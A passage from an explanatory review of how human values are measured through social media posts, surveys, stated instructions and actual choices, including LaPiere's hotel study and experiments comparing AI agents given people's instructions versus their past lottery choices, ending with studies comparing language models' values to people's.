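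The formula also counts each person once, while the Reddit scores count texts, so someone who posts a hundred times has a hundred times the influence of someone who posts once. Many people never post. *(Mis)alignment Between Stance Expressed in Social Media Data and Public Opinion Surveys* (Joseph, Shugars and colleagues, 2021) reports that only 14% of the people in a large US survey gave a Twitter account, and that just over half of the valid accounts had ever sent a tweet.

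Selection matters less when a developer only wants to rank places. If Reddit users differ from their neighbours in the same way everywhere, every score shifts equally and the order is still right. A uniform difference is more plausible for Ohio and Alabama than for Australia and Peru, where Reddit users probably come from very different parts of the population. This could be one reason the US comparison worked and the international one didn't.

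### What people write about, and for whom

A post can express a value only if its topic involves that value. In the Reddit data, a forum for combat footage was among the highest scoring for security, a forum for people whose pets had died was near the top for benevolence, and forums about debt and dividends were near the top for power. A national subreddit whose users spent the summer of 2022 discussing a nearby war would therefore score higher on security than one whose users discussed restaurants, even if residents of both countries cared equally about safety.

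The volume of posts on a subject is also a poor measure of its importance. Joseph and colleagues searched their respondents' tweets for four subjects. They found 485,906 tweets about Trump and the election from 3,323 people (roughly 146 each) and 26,942 about lockdowns from 2,668 people (roughly ten each), although lockdowns affected most people's lives far more directly.

Yao and colleagues found that comparing countries on the same subjects, an obvious remedy, isn't neutral either. They let members of four Asian communities choose from a pool of realistic questions spanning 15 broad topics, and kept a question only if the participant judged it important, distinctive and plausible for their own culture. The communities differed in which situations they thought revealed their values. A fixed list of subjects could therefore reveal one country's priorities while largely hiding another's.

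The audience also matters, since Koo and colleagues showed that people express different values in different chats. One participant's messages scored high on achievement in a group devoted to finishing video games as fast as possible, which he attributed to the group's topic. Another said that he and a close friend would get on better if they were "less benevolent towards each other". Between them, teasing was a sign of closeness and politeness a sign of distance, so a program that scored only the words would infer the opposite.

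Reddit posts are read and voted on mostly by strangers. Borenstein and colleagues dropped texts with fewer than ten upvotes, so their scores reflect what each forum's users upvoted. This filter removes low-quality text, as intended, but it also removes some disagreement. For example, a religious believer's unpopular comment in a mostly secular forum would be missing, even though the believer is as much a resident of the state as anyone else.

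Platforms influence which posts get votes by deciding what people see. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* argues that ranking posts by predicted clicks and likes favours enjoyment and novelty. In that study, X users chose which values they wanted to see more or less of, and the researchers reordered 188 feeds to match. The new order was almost uncorrelated with the platform's own (a rank correlation of 0.06). Popular posts are therefore doubtful evidence even of what the platform's own users want to see.

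### Mentioning a value and holding it

People often bring up a value because they reject it or think it is under threat. The Reddit forums with the highest mention scores for tradition include r/religion and r/atheism, and both have a negative stance towards it. Contributors to r/monarchism also mention tradition often and, according to the classifier, negatively. The forums with the highest scores for conformity include ones about police brutality, bad neighbours and homeowners' associations. People may rarely mention values that everyone in their community shares, because they have no disagreement to argue about.

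Borenstein and colleagues calculated the correlation of 0.63 between tradition and religiosity from mention scores, which rise just as much when people criticize tradition as when they support it. In religious states, believers may be posting about their churches, and non-believers may also be complaining about them. Either way, the posts correctly indicate that people there discuss religion. But a model trained on the complaints would learn roughly the opposite of what most residents believe.

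The stance score is supposed to separate the two cases, but even people find stance hard to judge. About 6% of the lockdown tweets that Joseph and colleagues labelled mentioned homeschooling, and most of those came from exhausted parents. Many of these parents supported lockdowns on health grounds and were complaining about the burden, which is compatible with thinking the policy worthwhile. Similarly, someone who writes bitterly about caring for an elderly father may value family more than someone who never mentions theirs.

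Joseph and colleagues compared readers' labels with the posters' survey answers. Readers were good at recognising people with clear views. Excluding people who were neutral in the survey, over 90% of the posters they labelled as opposed to masks, vaccines or lockdowns had said the same in the survey. But readers almost never recognised neutral people. By the study's definitions, 37% of respondents were neutral on lockdowns and 44% on vaccines, so an average over posts would make this population look much more divided than it is.

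Some of the mismatch may come from the survey. Joseph and colleagues found that both survey respondents and readers of the tweets made errors, and that some people had changed their minds between the tweet and the survey. They regard surveys and tweets as complementary, and neither as the better measure in general.

### Who reads the posts

Epstein and colleagues reported low agreement between readers, 0.20 on average, across 32,370 sets of ratings, 30 from each of 1,079 people. One of their examples is a post that says not all disabilities are visible. Everyone who rated it thought it strongly expressed concern for all people, and nobody thought it expressed tradition. But some took it as a reminder to be humble about what one can tell from a person's appearance, while others saw little or no humility in it.

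For a population average, disagreement of this kind is mostly harmless noise. Individual raters agreed better with the average of the other raters (0.26) than with any one of them. Leanings that many raters share are more serious. Raters saw eight values more readily if they held those values themselves: achievement, stimulation, two kinds of power, two kinds of self-direction and two kinds of security. Most of these concern a person's own interests. Republicans were also more likely than other raters to see hedonism, self-direction, stimulation, humility and care for nature in a post. A country's values could therefore appear to change because a research team hired different raters.

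Language models make systematic errors when they label texts by value. *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* tested 20 models on 1,000 short Russian texts, 100 for each of the ten values. The models picked the right value 68% of the time. They labelled 29.5% of the universalism texts as benevolence, but only 2.9% of the benevolence texts as universalism. As a result, universalism received only 5.8% of the labels, though it accounted for 10% of the texts. Tradition, also 10% of the texts, received 6.7%. Measuring a population's values this way would understate how much its posts express concern for strangers and inherited customs.

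The models also differed greatly. One labelled 80% of the universalism texts as benevolence, while the most accurate model made comparatively few such mistakes, so two teams could rank the same country's values differently just by choosing different models. Some of the apparent errors may be correct, since the reference labels came from two other models, and both human checkers agreed with those labels on only 61% of the texts. But accuracy rose only to 71% when the test was limited to the texts where both checkers agreed with the labels.

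Researchers can correct for a known bias in how a model labels values. If people label a sample of the posts, researchers can estimate how often the model confuses each pair of values and adjust the totals. This correction relies on the assumption that the model makes the same mistakes across all the posts, which is doubtful when they are translated from many languages.

Models also lack context that the writer's friends have. In the study by Koo and colleagues, the model rated one participant low on universalism because it took a joke with his mother literally. In another chat, threatening and religious language came from an inside joke about *The Exorcist*. Participants often accepted the overall picture of a relationship despite such mistakes, which suggests that some of these errors average out.

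### AI in the text and in the answers

The Reddit posts date from before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so chatbots can't be the reason the study found no link between countries' posts and their questionnaire answers. Anyone who repeats the study with recent posts will have to consider the influence of chatbots.

Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and randomly gave 55 of them access to a language model. About half of those 55 used it little or not at all for the writing itself, and their essays resembled those of the group without access. The rest had the model write much of the text, and the share of their essays that took no side was 69% higher than in the group without access. These participants said their essays were less in their own voice, but they were about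 as satisfied with their essays as everyone else was.

The participants chose how much to use the model, so this comparison isn't fully random. People with no strong opinion about money may have been the most willing to let a model write for them. A second experiment avoids this problem. Abdulhai and colleagues had three models revise 86 essays about self-driving cars that students had written in 2021. The revisions changed the meaning even when the models were told to correct only the grammar. One student had concluded that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars. Claude Haiku's grammar correction changed this to say that the country wasn't ready until it could introduce them efficiently and enjoy the benefits.

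The models had also received an expert's comments on each draft, which may account for some changes of content, but the emotional tone changed even more without the comments. Even when told to make minimal edits, the models cut the number of pronouns by 31% to 56%, while the students' own revisions typically changed the frequency of any type of word by less than 5%. Personal stories, in which people often show what they care about without meaning to, tend to disappear along with the pronouns. All three models also moved the essays towards a more favourable view of the technology, so their edits add bias as well as noise.

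Something similar has happened in peer review, where people have reason to be careful. Abdulhai and colleagues compared about 18,000 reviews of papers submitted to a leading machine learning conference in 2026. Each paper had one review that a detection program attributed to a person and one that it attributed to a model. The reviews attributed to models gave scores a full point higher on average and focused less on whether the research was clear and significant. Differences in subject can't explain this, since each pair of reviews covered the same paper. Someone who used the reviews to find out what researchers value in a paper would partly be measuring the models' criteria.

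Chatbots can affect questionnaire answers too. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) had 200 American adults write advice on three dilemmas that each set someone's own interests against other people's. Participants filled in a short version of the Portrait Values Questionnaire after each dilemma. Before giving advice on the second one, 150 of them discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions not to recommend anything or advocate any values. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations.

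Participants who had the conversation gave personal values 0.31 to 0.43 points more weight relative to social values than the readers did, on the six-point scale. Most of this difference came from achievement and power, which rose by 0.54 to 0.59 points relative to the person's other values. That rise is about the size of the gap between universalism and achievement in the New Zealand students' ratings. The conversation took nearly four minutes longer than the reading, so some of the effect may come from thinking about the dilemma for longer.

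By the third dilemma, which nobody discussed with a model, the difference had almost disappeared, so the effect is a minor problem for most surveys. Even if one respondent in ten had just finished such a conversation, the average would move by only about 0.04 points. But the advice participants wrote after the conversation shared more words and ideas with their own model's messages than with another participant's conversation about the same dilemma. Participants' priorities drifted back within minutes, but if they had posted that advice online, researchers could still have collected it later.

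## When people's statements and choices disagree

The best-known study of the gap between statements and actions found that people acted better than they said they would. People tend to expect choices to be less flattering than statements, and also more honest, because making a choice usually means giving up more than answering a questionnaire or writing a post does.

### A tour of American hotels

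The sociologist Richard LaPiere first compared attitudes with hotel policies in the late 1920s. English hotels excluded non-white guests more often than French ones, which matched what people in the two countries told him in conversation. But a hotel's policy is also a statement, and he wanted to see how staff treated guests at the front desk.

From 1930 to 1932, LaPiere travelled across the United States with a young Chinese couple. Hostile stereotypes of Chinese people were common, and the law restricted their immigration and barred them from owning land. According to the lecture slides *Attitudes and Behaviour*, the three visited 184 restaurants and cafés and 67 hotels, tourist homes and "auto camps", where motorists could spend the night. Only one of the 251 businesses, a shabby auto camp, turned them away. LaPiere judged that 72 of the restaurants treated them better than usual. *From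 Attitudes to Behaviour* (Armitage and Christian, 2003) reports that he took notes without telling the couple.

Six months after each visit, he wrote to the business and asked whether it would accept "members of the Chinese race" as guests. He also got answers from businesses the three had not visited.

| Reply | Businesses they had visited | Businesses they had not visited |
|---|---|---|
| No | 118 | 113 |
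| Not sure | 9 | 14 |
| Yes | 1 | 1 |

Of the visited businesses that replied, 92% said they would refuse Chinese guests, although nearly all of them had recently served two. Businesses that hadn't been visited answered similarly (88%), so the visits probably hadn't changed anyone's mind.

Missing replies can't explain the gap. About half of the visited businesses didn't reply, but even if all of them would have said yes, the 118 refusals would still be 47% of the businesses LaPiere wrote to, and at most one of those 118 businesses had refused the couple in person.

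Other flaws are more serious. A waiter or desk clerk usually dealt with the couple, while the owner or manager probably answered the letter. LaPiere, a white academic, was usually with them, though businesses also served the couple 31 times when he wasn't. The two were charming and well dressed and spoke English without a foreign accent, whereas an owner who read the letter may have imagined very different guests.

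Despite these flaws, the study is a good reason not to assume that people's actions always look worse than their statements. Turning the couple away would have meant losing money and causing a scene, while a "no" by post had almost no consequences for the owner and agreed with prevailing opinion. Where most people condemn open racism, statements can look better than actions. The slides cite research from the 1980s onwards in which many white people say they aren't prejudiced, while people with Arab or Black names still face discrimination when they look for a home to rent. In both periods, people's statements were closer than their actions to what their society approved of.

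The visits don't show that the hoteliers had tolerant values either. Some may have disliked the couple but wanted their money. A business's behaviour most directly shows that it preferred serving these guests to refusing them, given everything a refusal would have involved.

Dockery and Bedeian (1989), in *Attitudes versus actions*, argue that LaPiere never meant to show a gap between attitudes and behaviour, though textbooks often attribute that lesson to him. He defined an attitude as a tendency to act in a certain way, so in his view the visits revealed the attitude that the letters failed to measure. Sechrest (2010), in *Not all attitudes are created equal*, likewise holds that observers can infer attitudes only from behaviour.

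Under this definition, actions automatically override questionnaire answers when the two disagree. The definition also understates the effects statements can have. Answering a letter is behaviour too, and a Chinese traveller who received one of those 118 replies would presumably have gone elsewhere.

### Hurdles of different heights

The psychologist Donald Campbell argued in 1963 that LaPiere's hoteliers may not have been inconsistent. Refusing an imagined group by post is much easier than refusing two polite people at the desk, so a moderately prejudiced owner could do the first and still accept the guests in person.

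In a hypothetical example, three owners are rated for prejudice on a scale from 0 to 10. An owner refuses by letter only if their rating is at least 3, and in person only if it is at least 9.

| Owner | Prejudice | Reply to the letter | Behaviour at the desk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | Accepts | Serves the couple |
| Bill | 6 | Refuses | Serves the couple |
| Carl | 10 | Refuses | Turns the couple away |

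A single level of prejudice explains both of Bill's responses, even though they seem contradictory. An owner would contradict himself if he welcomed Chinese guests by letter but turned them away in person, because welcoming them by letter is harder. Only one business turned the couple away, so LaPiere's results contain at most one such case.

Hurdles of different heights also make correlations misleading. Suppose 92 of 100 owners refuse by letter, and one of those 92 also refuses in person. None of them is inconsistent in Campbell's sense. The covariance between the two refusals is the share who refuse both ways minus the product of the two separate shares, or 0.01 − 0.92 × 0.01 = 0.0008. Dividing by the standard deviations, about 0.27 and 0.10, gives a correlation of only 0.03. A researcher who saw only that figure might conclude that the letters had nothing to do with the owners' attitudes.

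Kaiser and Wilson (2019), in *The Campbell Paradigm as a Behavior-Predictive Reinterpretation of the Classical Tripartite Model*, turn Campbell's idea into a way of measuring attitudes. They treat a statement as one more act, usually a cheap one. Someone who cares a little about the environment may express concern on a survey. Someone who cares more may also recycle or cycle to work, and only a very committed person gives up owning a car. The costs can be money, time, effort or other people's disapproval. Kaiser and Wilson use the *Rasch model*, which leaves room for chance:

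ln(p / (1 − p)) = strength of attitude − cost of the act

Here p is the probability that the person performs the act. Someone with an attitude of 2 has an 88% chance of performing an act with a difficulty of 0 and a 12% chance of performing one with a difficulty of 4.

The method risks circularity, because an attitude inferred from certain acts can't then explain those same acts. To avoid this, Kaiser and Wilson infer the attitude from one set of responses and use it to predict others. In data from the 1984 US presidential election, they combined each person's answers to 44 items about their opinions of and feelings towards Ronald Reagan and Walter Mondale. With the combined answers, the probability of correctly distinguishing a Reagan voter from a Mondale voter rose from 58% to 87%. This is a favourable case, because the votes were self-reported and marking one name on a ballot takes no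 more effort than marking the other. But it shows that statements can predict a choice very well when little hinders people from acting on them.

The approach requires the actions to rank in roughly the same order of difficulty for everyone, which researchers have to check. In LaPiere's case, an owner with empty rooms would have lost more by refusing than an owner with a full hotel. When the order holds, a developer can learn from both records without declaring either wrong. Bill's letter shows that his prejudice is at least 3, and his behaviour at the desk shows it is below 9.

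### General attitudes and specific acts

Hurdles explain only part of the disagreement, because a question and an act may also concern different things. Ajzen and Fishbein (1977), in *Attitude-Behavior Relations*, describe attitudes and behaviour by four elements: the action, its target, its context and its time. After reviewing the research, they concluded that attitudes and behaviour are strongly related only when at least the action and the target match. In LaPiere's study the targets differed, because the letter asked about Chinese people in general and the visits involved one couple.

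In 1979, the psychologists Davidson and Jaccard tested the rule with married women. They asked about attitudes at four levels of detail and recorded whether the women used oral contraceptives over the following two years.

| Attitude towards | Correlation with use |
|---|---|
| Birth control | 0.08 |
| Oral contraceptives | 0.32 |
| Using oral contraceptives | 0.53 |
| Using oral contraceptives during the next two years | 0.57 |

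A researcher who had asked only about birth control in general would have concluded that attitudes barely matter. Naming the product and the action accounts for nearly all of the improvement, as Ajzen and Fishbein's rule implies, and specifying the time period adds little.

Many early studies asked general questions, which helps to explain why they found such weak links between attitudes and behaviour. Armitage and Christian describe a 1937 study in which students' attitudes to cheating correlated at 0.02 with how much they cheated, even though the questionnaire was highly reliable. In 1969, Allan Wicker reviewed 42 studies and found a typical correlation of about 0.15, with few above 0.30. He concluded that attitudes were more likely to have little or no relation to behaviour than a close one.

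Later reviews are more encouraging. In 1995, Stephen Kraus pooled eight studies that varied how closely the attitude matched the behaviour, and found that specific attitudes predicted specific acts much more reliably than general attitudes did. Intentions are even more specific, because people report what they plan to do. A 1988 review found an average correlation of 0.53 between intentions and behaviour. A 2001 review of 185 studies covered the *theory of planned behaviour*, which predicts acts from people's intentions and how much control they think they have. On average, the theory explained 27% of the variation in later behaviour, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.52.

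One of the many sources of the remaining 73% is that people can't always do what they want. A woman who would like to cycle to work but lives 40 kilometres away will drive. Anyone who inferred her values from her commute would underestimate her concern for the environment. Mixed feelings are another source. *Cognitive-Affective Inconsistency and Ambivalence* (2020) reports that an attitude predicts behaviour better when a person's thoughts and feelings about the subject agree. If someone thinks exercise is good for him but hates doing it, it is hard to predict from his overall rating of exercise whether he will do it.

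Basic values are about as general as an attitude can be, so by Ajzen and Fishbein's rule a questionnaire score for universalism should be a weak predictor of any single act. This would explain why Boyd and colleagues found so few links between questionnaire values and everyday behaviour, and why Yao and colleagues' value profiles were a poor guide to people's priorities in specific situations.

A general value should do better at predicting the total of many acts. Kaiser and Wilson mention a long tradition in attitude research of comparing single answers with single acts and whole scales with whole sets of acts. The advantage of adding acts together follows from a short formula. If a value correlates at r with each of k acts, and the acts correlate at c with one another, then:

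correlation with the total = k × r / √(k + k(k − 1) × c)

Suppose universalism correlates at only 0.2 with each of 20 acts, such as giving to a charity or signing a petition, and these acts correlate at 0.1 with one another. Universalism's correlation with the total of the acts is then 20 × 0.2 / √(20 + 38), or about 0.53. The numerator is the value's combined covariance with the acts, and the denominator is the standard deviation of their total. The correlation with the total is higher because each act also has its own causes, such as a persuasive fundraiser or an empty wallet, and these largely cancel out when the acts are added together.

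A weak link between a value and a single act is therefore poor evidence that the questionnaire measured the value badly. But an assistant usually advises on one decision at a time, and even an accurate profile of a person's general values is a weak guide to a single decision.

### Instructions or past choices for an AI agent

PRISM (2024), a dataset by Kirk and colleagues, provided an early comparison of this kind for language models. Participants said in a survey what they wanted from language models, then rated models' replies in live conversations. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment* (Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues, 2025) cites PRISM's finding that the preferences people showed in conversation differed from those they had stated beforehand.

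The ratings were likely to differ somewhat from the survey answers, because the survey concerned replies in general while each rating concerned particular replies on a particular topic. People also give up nothing when they rate a reply, so the ratings are weaker evidence than choices that require a sacrifice. Rodemann and colleagues use the finding to argue that developers should align models with explicit principles before they try to match observed behaviour. They think people are reasonably good at defining rational principles but rather bad at following them.

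*Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) tested how well people can state the principles behind their own choices. Ellis and Huang were interested in AI agents that act on someone's behalf. A traveller might tell an agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and end up with a non-refundable ticket and a very long layover. The traveller never ruled out long layovers, but their past bookings might have shown that they always avoid them.

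The experiment used lotteries, such as a choice between a certain sum and a gamble on a larger one. Ellis and Huang recruited American adults online between February and April 2026 and analysed the results for 267. They had excluded six people whose instructions were useless and 23 who had pasted text into them. The main part of the experiment went as follows:

1. Each person chose between two lotteries, 13 times.
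2. They wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them between similar lotteries. They could look back at their own choices and had to spend at least a minute on this.
3. They made 13 new choices themselves, without knowing that the researchers would use them to score the agents.

Each person's bonus depended on a lottery that either they or an agent had picked, so people had a reason to choose carefully and write clearly. Ellis and Huang then gave Claude Opus 4.5 either each person's first 13 choices or their written instructions, and had it predict that person's new choices.

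| What the prediction used | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| Choices on two easy questions | 68% |
| The person's instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from the person's choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |
| A standard economic model fitted to the 13 choices | 75% |

The agent given the choices got about 0.4 more questions right per person than the agent given the instructions, a difference that is small, though statistically significant (p < 0.001). But the agent given no information about the person already got 65% right, because some of the lotteries were plainly better than their alternatives. Compared with that baseline, the instructions added about six percentage points and the choices about nine.

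Two choices were enough to match the instructions if they came from the harder questions or from those designed to reveal departures from standard theory. Choices on easy questions help less because nearly everyone answers them the same way. A developer could therefore learn about as much from two well-chosen questions as from a paragraph of instructions, at least about attitudes to risk.

### Why the instructions did worse

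Ellis and Huang think the main problem is that people find their preferences hard to put into words. To test this, they gave Claude each person's first 13 choices and the same writing task. A separate agent that received only Claude's text predicted 73% of the new choices, an accuracy statistically indistinguishable from that of the agent given the choices themselves. A written description can evidently convey the information in the choices, though most people's own descriptions conveyed less of it.

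People's instructions averaged 239 characters and Claude's averaged 1,546. Words like "highest" and "chance" were five times as frequent in the human texts, while "expected" and "value" were seven times as frequent in Claude's. Some people may have been unable to describe what they wanted, and others may not have tried very hard, but the experiment doesn't distinguish between them. Claude's texts are not stated preferences in the usual sense, because they summarise what people did and nobody asked the participants whether they agreed with the summary.

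Ellis and Huang also report that the difference between the two agents "essentially closes" as a person's instructions become more similar in meaning to Claude's, but their figures support a weaker claim. Similarity explained only about 1% of the variation in the size of the difference. Even at the highest possible similarity, the fitted line implies an average difference of about eight percentage points in one direction or the other.

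People whose choices departed from standard economic theory benefited most from having an agent that used their choices. Suppose someone prefers a certain $30 to an 80% chance of $40. In the theory, a lottery is worth the probability of the prize times u, the value the person places on it, so this preference means:

u($30) > 0.8 × u($40)

Under expected utility theory, someone who prefers a certain $30 to an 80% chance of $40 should also prefer a 25% chance of $30 to a 20% chance of $40, because cutting both probabilities to a quarter scales both expected utilities equally. Yet many people switch to the larger prize. Economists call this the *common ratio effect*, one of the patterns associated with Maurice Allais, who described such violations of the theory in 1953.

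The first 13 questions gave each participant four chances to switch in this way, in either direction. A quarter of the participants never switched, and the two agents predicted them about equally well. Each additional switch reduced the accuracy of the agent with the instructions by 4.1 points and that of the agent with the choices by 2.6. Ellis and Huang suggest that people who switch more weigh more considerations, which they combine automatically when choosing but find hard to explain in a prompt. Careless answers would also produce switches and make anyone harder to predict.

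### Who is better served by which record

The choices predicted better for 46% of participants, the instructions predicted better for 28%, and the two tied for 27%. Ellis and Huang interpret this as substantial variation between people.

Much of the split could be due to chance, because each person faced only 13 new questions and the two agents made different predictions on 25% of them, or about three per person. Whenever the agents differ, exactly one is right, and the overall accuracy figures imply that the agent given the choices was right about 57% of the time. If that probability were the same for everyone and disagreements were scattered at random, that agent would be more accurate for about 49% of people, less accurate for 29% and equally accurate for 22%. This is close to what Ellis and Huang observed. The link with Allais-type switches suggests that some of the variation is real,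 but the split alone is weak evidence that a particular user belongs to a group that instructions serve better.

Participants also had to decide whether a further agent should receive their choices or their instructions. Leaving out ties, 56% picked the one that turned out to predict them better, which is not significantly more than chance. The decision was hard, since even always picking the choices would have been right for only 62% of people. A participant could hardly have known in advance which source the three or so disagreements would favor.

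The participants' beliefs are better evidence that they misjudged the two methods. Later in the experiment, Ellis and Huang asked them to guess how many of the 13 choices each agent had predicted correctly, and paid them for correct guesses. People who had picked their instructions believed that the instructions worked better, although the choices worked better on average. People who had picked their choices were right that the choices worked better, but they greatly overestimated the difference. A product that lets users pick what it learns about them from would therefore respect their wishes, but it wouldn't reliably give them the more accurate agent.

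Ellis and Huang repeated the analysis with GPT-5.4 and got similar main results, except with the AI-written instructions. GPT-5.4 was 71% accurate with instructions it had written itself, no better than with those people wrote for themselves, but 74% accurate with instructions Claude had written. The quality of the instructions evidently mattered more than which model read them.

The models also differed in how they handled conflicts between the choices and the instructions. Ellis and Huang gave each model both records. When the two implied different lotteries, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time. Ellis and Huang attribute this difference to the companies' training methods, but they didn't test that explanation. A developer who supplies both records without saying which should prevail leaves that decision to the model, so switching models could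 unintentionally change the result.

### What later lottery choices can and cannot show

Scoring both agents by later choices favors the one given earlier choices. Two of the new questions repeated old ones with ten times the money, and most of the others were slight variations. In Ajzen and Fishbein's terms, the old and new choices matched almost perfectly in action, target, context and time, while Ellis and Huang had encouraged people to write flexible guidance for a range of situations. The matching rule would predict this result. An instruction such as "avoid anything that could leave me with nothing" might have been more useful for choosing a pension or an insurance policy, where 13 small lotteries are a less obvious guide.

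The score also counts repeated mistakes as preferences. Suppose a participant writes that she wants the highest average payment, but in both rounds she is distracted by a large jackpot and chooses it. The agent that copies her earlier choice is marked right, and the agent that follows her rule is marked wrong. She might prefer the second agent's decision if someone pointed out the difference. Rodemann and colleagues claim that people define principles better than they follow them. That would apply to her, but the experiment can't test it because it treats the later choice as correct by definition.

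Researchers could instead show participants the questions on which the agents disagreed and ask which decision they wanted to keep. That would let people take back a careless choice. But their answer would be another statement, so this test might favour the instructions for the same reason the actual test favours the choices.

For lotteries, later choices are still a fairly reasonable standard, because the participants were spending their own bonus and had little reason to impress anybody. Ellis and Huang recognise that the problem is harder when people are impatient in ways they regret, or when they want approval, because their true preferences may be unclear.

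Moral values raise that problem constantly, but lottery choices barely involve them. Only the participant gains or loses, so the choices offer no opportunity to be generous, honest or loyal. At most, they may indicate how much the participant values security and stimulation. They can't show whether someone would put the environment before a career, and a real career choice wouldn't show this clearly either. A student who takes a well-paid job at a polluting company may care little about nature, or may have debts and no other offer.

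Whether an agent should copy the choices it predicts depends on whether those choices deserve moral authority, however accurate its predictions are. An agent that had learned from LaPiere's visits would have given the Chinese couple a room, and one that had learned from the letters would have turned them away. Most readers today would prefer the first agent, mainly because it treats the couple decently, and they would still prefer it if the letters had predicted the hoteliers' behaviour perfectly.

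A closer test for moral values would use choices that affect other people. Participants could divide real bonuses between themselves and strangers, write instructions for an agent that will do the same, and then divide new bonuses themselves. Varying how much generosity costs, and whether anyone is watching, would help separate participants' values from how hard it is to act on them.

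## Models compared with human survey answers, writing and decisions

Studies comparing GPT-4o, a model from 2024, with people have reached widely different results. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used survey answers and placed GPT-4o 81% further from the average person than people typically are from one another. *Lessons Without Borders?* (Wu and Piper, 2026) asked for the morals of stories and found that GPT-4o's answers were closer to individual readers' answers than the readers' answers were to each other. *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* (Arunasalam, Celik and colleagues, 2025) gave GPT-4o 30 tasks, such as choosing a flight, and found that its decisions differed significantly from people's on 28 of them. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested the smaller GPT-4o-mini and nine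 other models on personal dilemmas and found that models justify their judgements with a narrower range of values than people do.

All four findings can be true at once, because the researchers set different tasks, recruited different people and measured different things.

| Human baseline | Measure | Result | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey answers of about 95,000 people (Zhang and colleagues) | Distance from the average person on ten Schwartz values | Closed models 86.7% further out than people typically are from each other, open models 42.7% | Language models decided which values each question measures |
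| 51,776 judgements with reasons from a Reddit forum (Russo and colleagues) | Share of value mentions that go to the ten commonest values | Models 81.6%, people 35.2% | One forum; a language model extracted the values; older models |
| 588 story morals from readers in 14 languages (Wu and Piper) | Share of morals that express each Schwartz value | Models over-represent security and benevolence, and under-represent power, achievement and hedonism | 14 stories; the labelling models also wrote the model morals |
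| Decisions of 100 US crowdworkers on 30 tasks (Arunasalam and colleagues) | Significance tests | All six models differ from people on 21 tasks | Imaginary choices; models from 2024 or earlier |

Researchers can also study a model's values without comparing them with people's. In *What does ChatGPT return about human values?*, Fischer, Luczak-Roesch and Karl (2023) asked GPT-3.5 to elaborate on items from Schwartz's questionnaire and used the Personal Values Dictionary to check whether the text expressed the intended value. It mostly did, so they found little evidence of bias. But a model can write faithfully about every value and still have different priorities from most people. GPT-3.5 differed from people on 26 of the 30 everyday tasks, and its survey answers were even further from the average person's than GPT-4o's.

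### Survey answers converted into Schwartz values

Zhang and colleagues put 242 questions from the World Values Survey to 106 models. Most of these questions weren't written to measure Schwartz's ten values, so the researchers had to convert the answers:

1. Five language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, labelled each question with the values it concerns, and a majority vote settled the labels.
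2. The researchers turned each answer into a number from 0 to 1.
3. They averaged the numbers for all the questions that share a value, which gave every person and model ten scores.
4. They measured the distance between each model's scores and the average person's, which is the square root of the sum of the ten squared differences.

The average distance was 0.984 for the models that the study classes as closed, which is 86.7% larger than the average distance of 0.527 between two people. A closed model is normally one that outsiders can't download, but this group also includes DeepSeek's chat model and Kimi K2, which anyone can download.

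This average is a poor guide to any particular model. The excess was 2% for Doubao 1.5, 15% for Claude Opus 4.6, 85% for GPT-5 and 186% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The twelve closed models with published individual results average about 80%, and half of them come from OpenAI.

It also compares a model's distance from the average person with the distance between two people, which makes the models look less unusual than a like-for-like comparison would. If a and b are two random people's scores and m is the average, then a − b = (a − m) − (b − m). Squaring both sides gives a cross term that averages to zero, so the mean squared distance between two people is twice the mean squared distance from one person to the average. A typical person is therefore about 0.527 / √2, or 0.37, from the average, and the closed models are about 2.6 times as far from it.

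The conversion into values is less convincing. One question asks how important friends are in the respondent's life. All five labelling models assigned it to stimulation and conformity, and Zhang and colleagues treat such unanimity as a sign of high confidence. But in Schwartz's theory, caring about people close to you is benevolence. Under these labels, anyone who says that friends are very important gets a higher score for stimulation, which is about excitement and novelty.

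The results for people are another warning sign about the conversion. It ranks power second of the ten values in the average human profile. But *Value Hierarchies across Cultures* (Schwartz and Bardi, 2001) found striking agreement across societies that prosocial values such as honesty matter a lot and power values such as wealth matter much less, and the New Zealand students ranked power last. The converted power score doesn't seem to measure power in Schwartz's sense.

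This undermines the study's claim that models have settled at a "socially endorsed extreme". Zhang and colleagues sorted the survey respondents into five groups. Nine of the twelve closed models most resembled the smallest group, about 10.5% of people, who scored high on stimulation, power and self-direction. The researchers suggest that training amplifies the values people describe most favourably.

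But these values don't fit that explanation. In *Value priorities and social desirability* (1997), Schwartz and his colleagues found that people who give more socially desirable answers tend to put less weight on stimulation, self-direction and power. If training pushed models towards whatever wins approval, it should have moved them away from the group they resemble.

An actual Schwartz questionnaire also gives different results. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave ten models the 40-item Portrait Values Questionnaire. The models scored highest on self-direction, universalism and benevolence, and lowest on power, achievement and tradition. Their average profile correlated at 0.91 with that of 47 Americans. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 were in both studies, so the choice of models can't fully explain the difference, and the labels probably account for much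 of it.

Two other features of the method may add to the distance. First, Zhang and colleagues don't subtract each respondent's own average, so a general habit of choosing high ratings would count as a difference in all ten values. Huang and colleagues report that models gave systematically higher scores than people. Second, scores for power and stimulation may depend on very few questions. In Zhang and colleagues' steering experiments, every reported change in power is close to a multiple of one sixth and every change in stimulation is a multiple of one eighth, as would happen if each score averaged only two questions. If the main comparison used equally few, a couple of answers could have put a model in the extreme group.

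The models also answered each question under 625 different prompts, which combined five levels each of economic hardship, social norms, risks to the community and social rank. The survey respondents answered without these prompts, so models and people didn't answer quite the same questions. Strong pressure mostly lowered the models' stimulation scores, so it doesn't explain why those scores were high.

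The study still shows that most of the models gave unusual answers to these questions, because they were further from their closest country than any two countries were from each other. It doesn't reliably show which values make them unusual.

### Reasons for moral judgements

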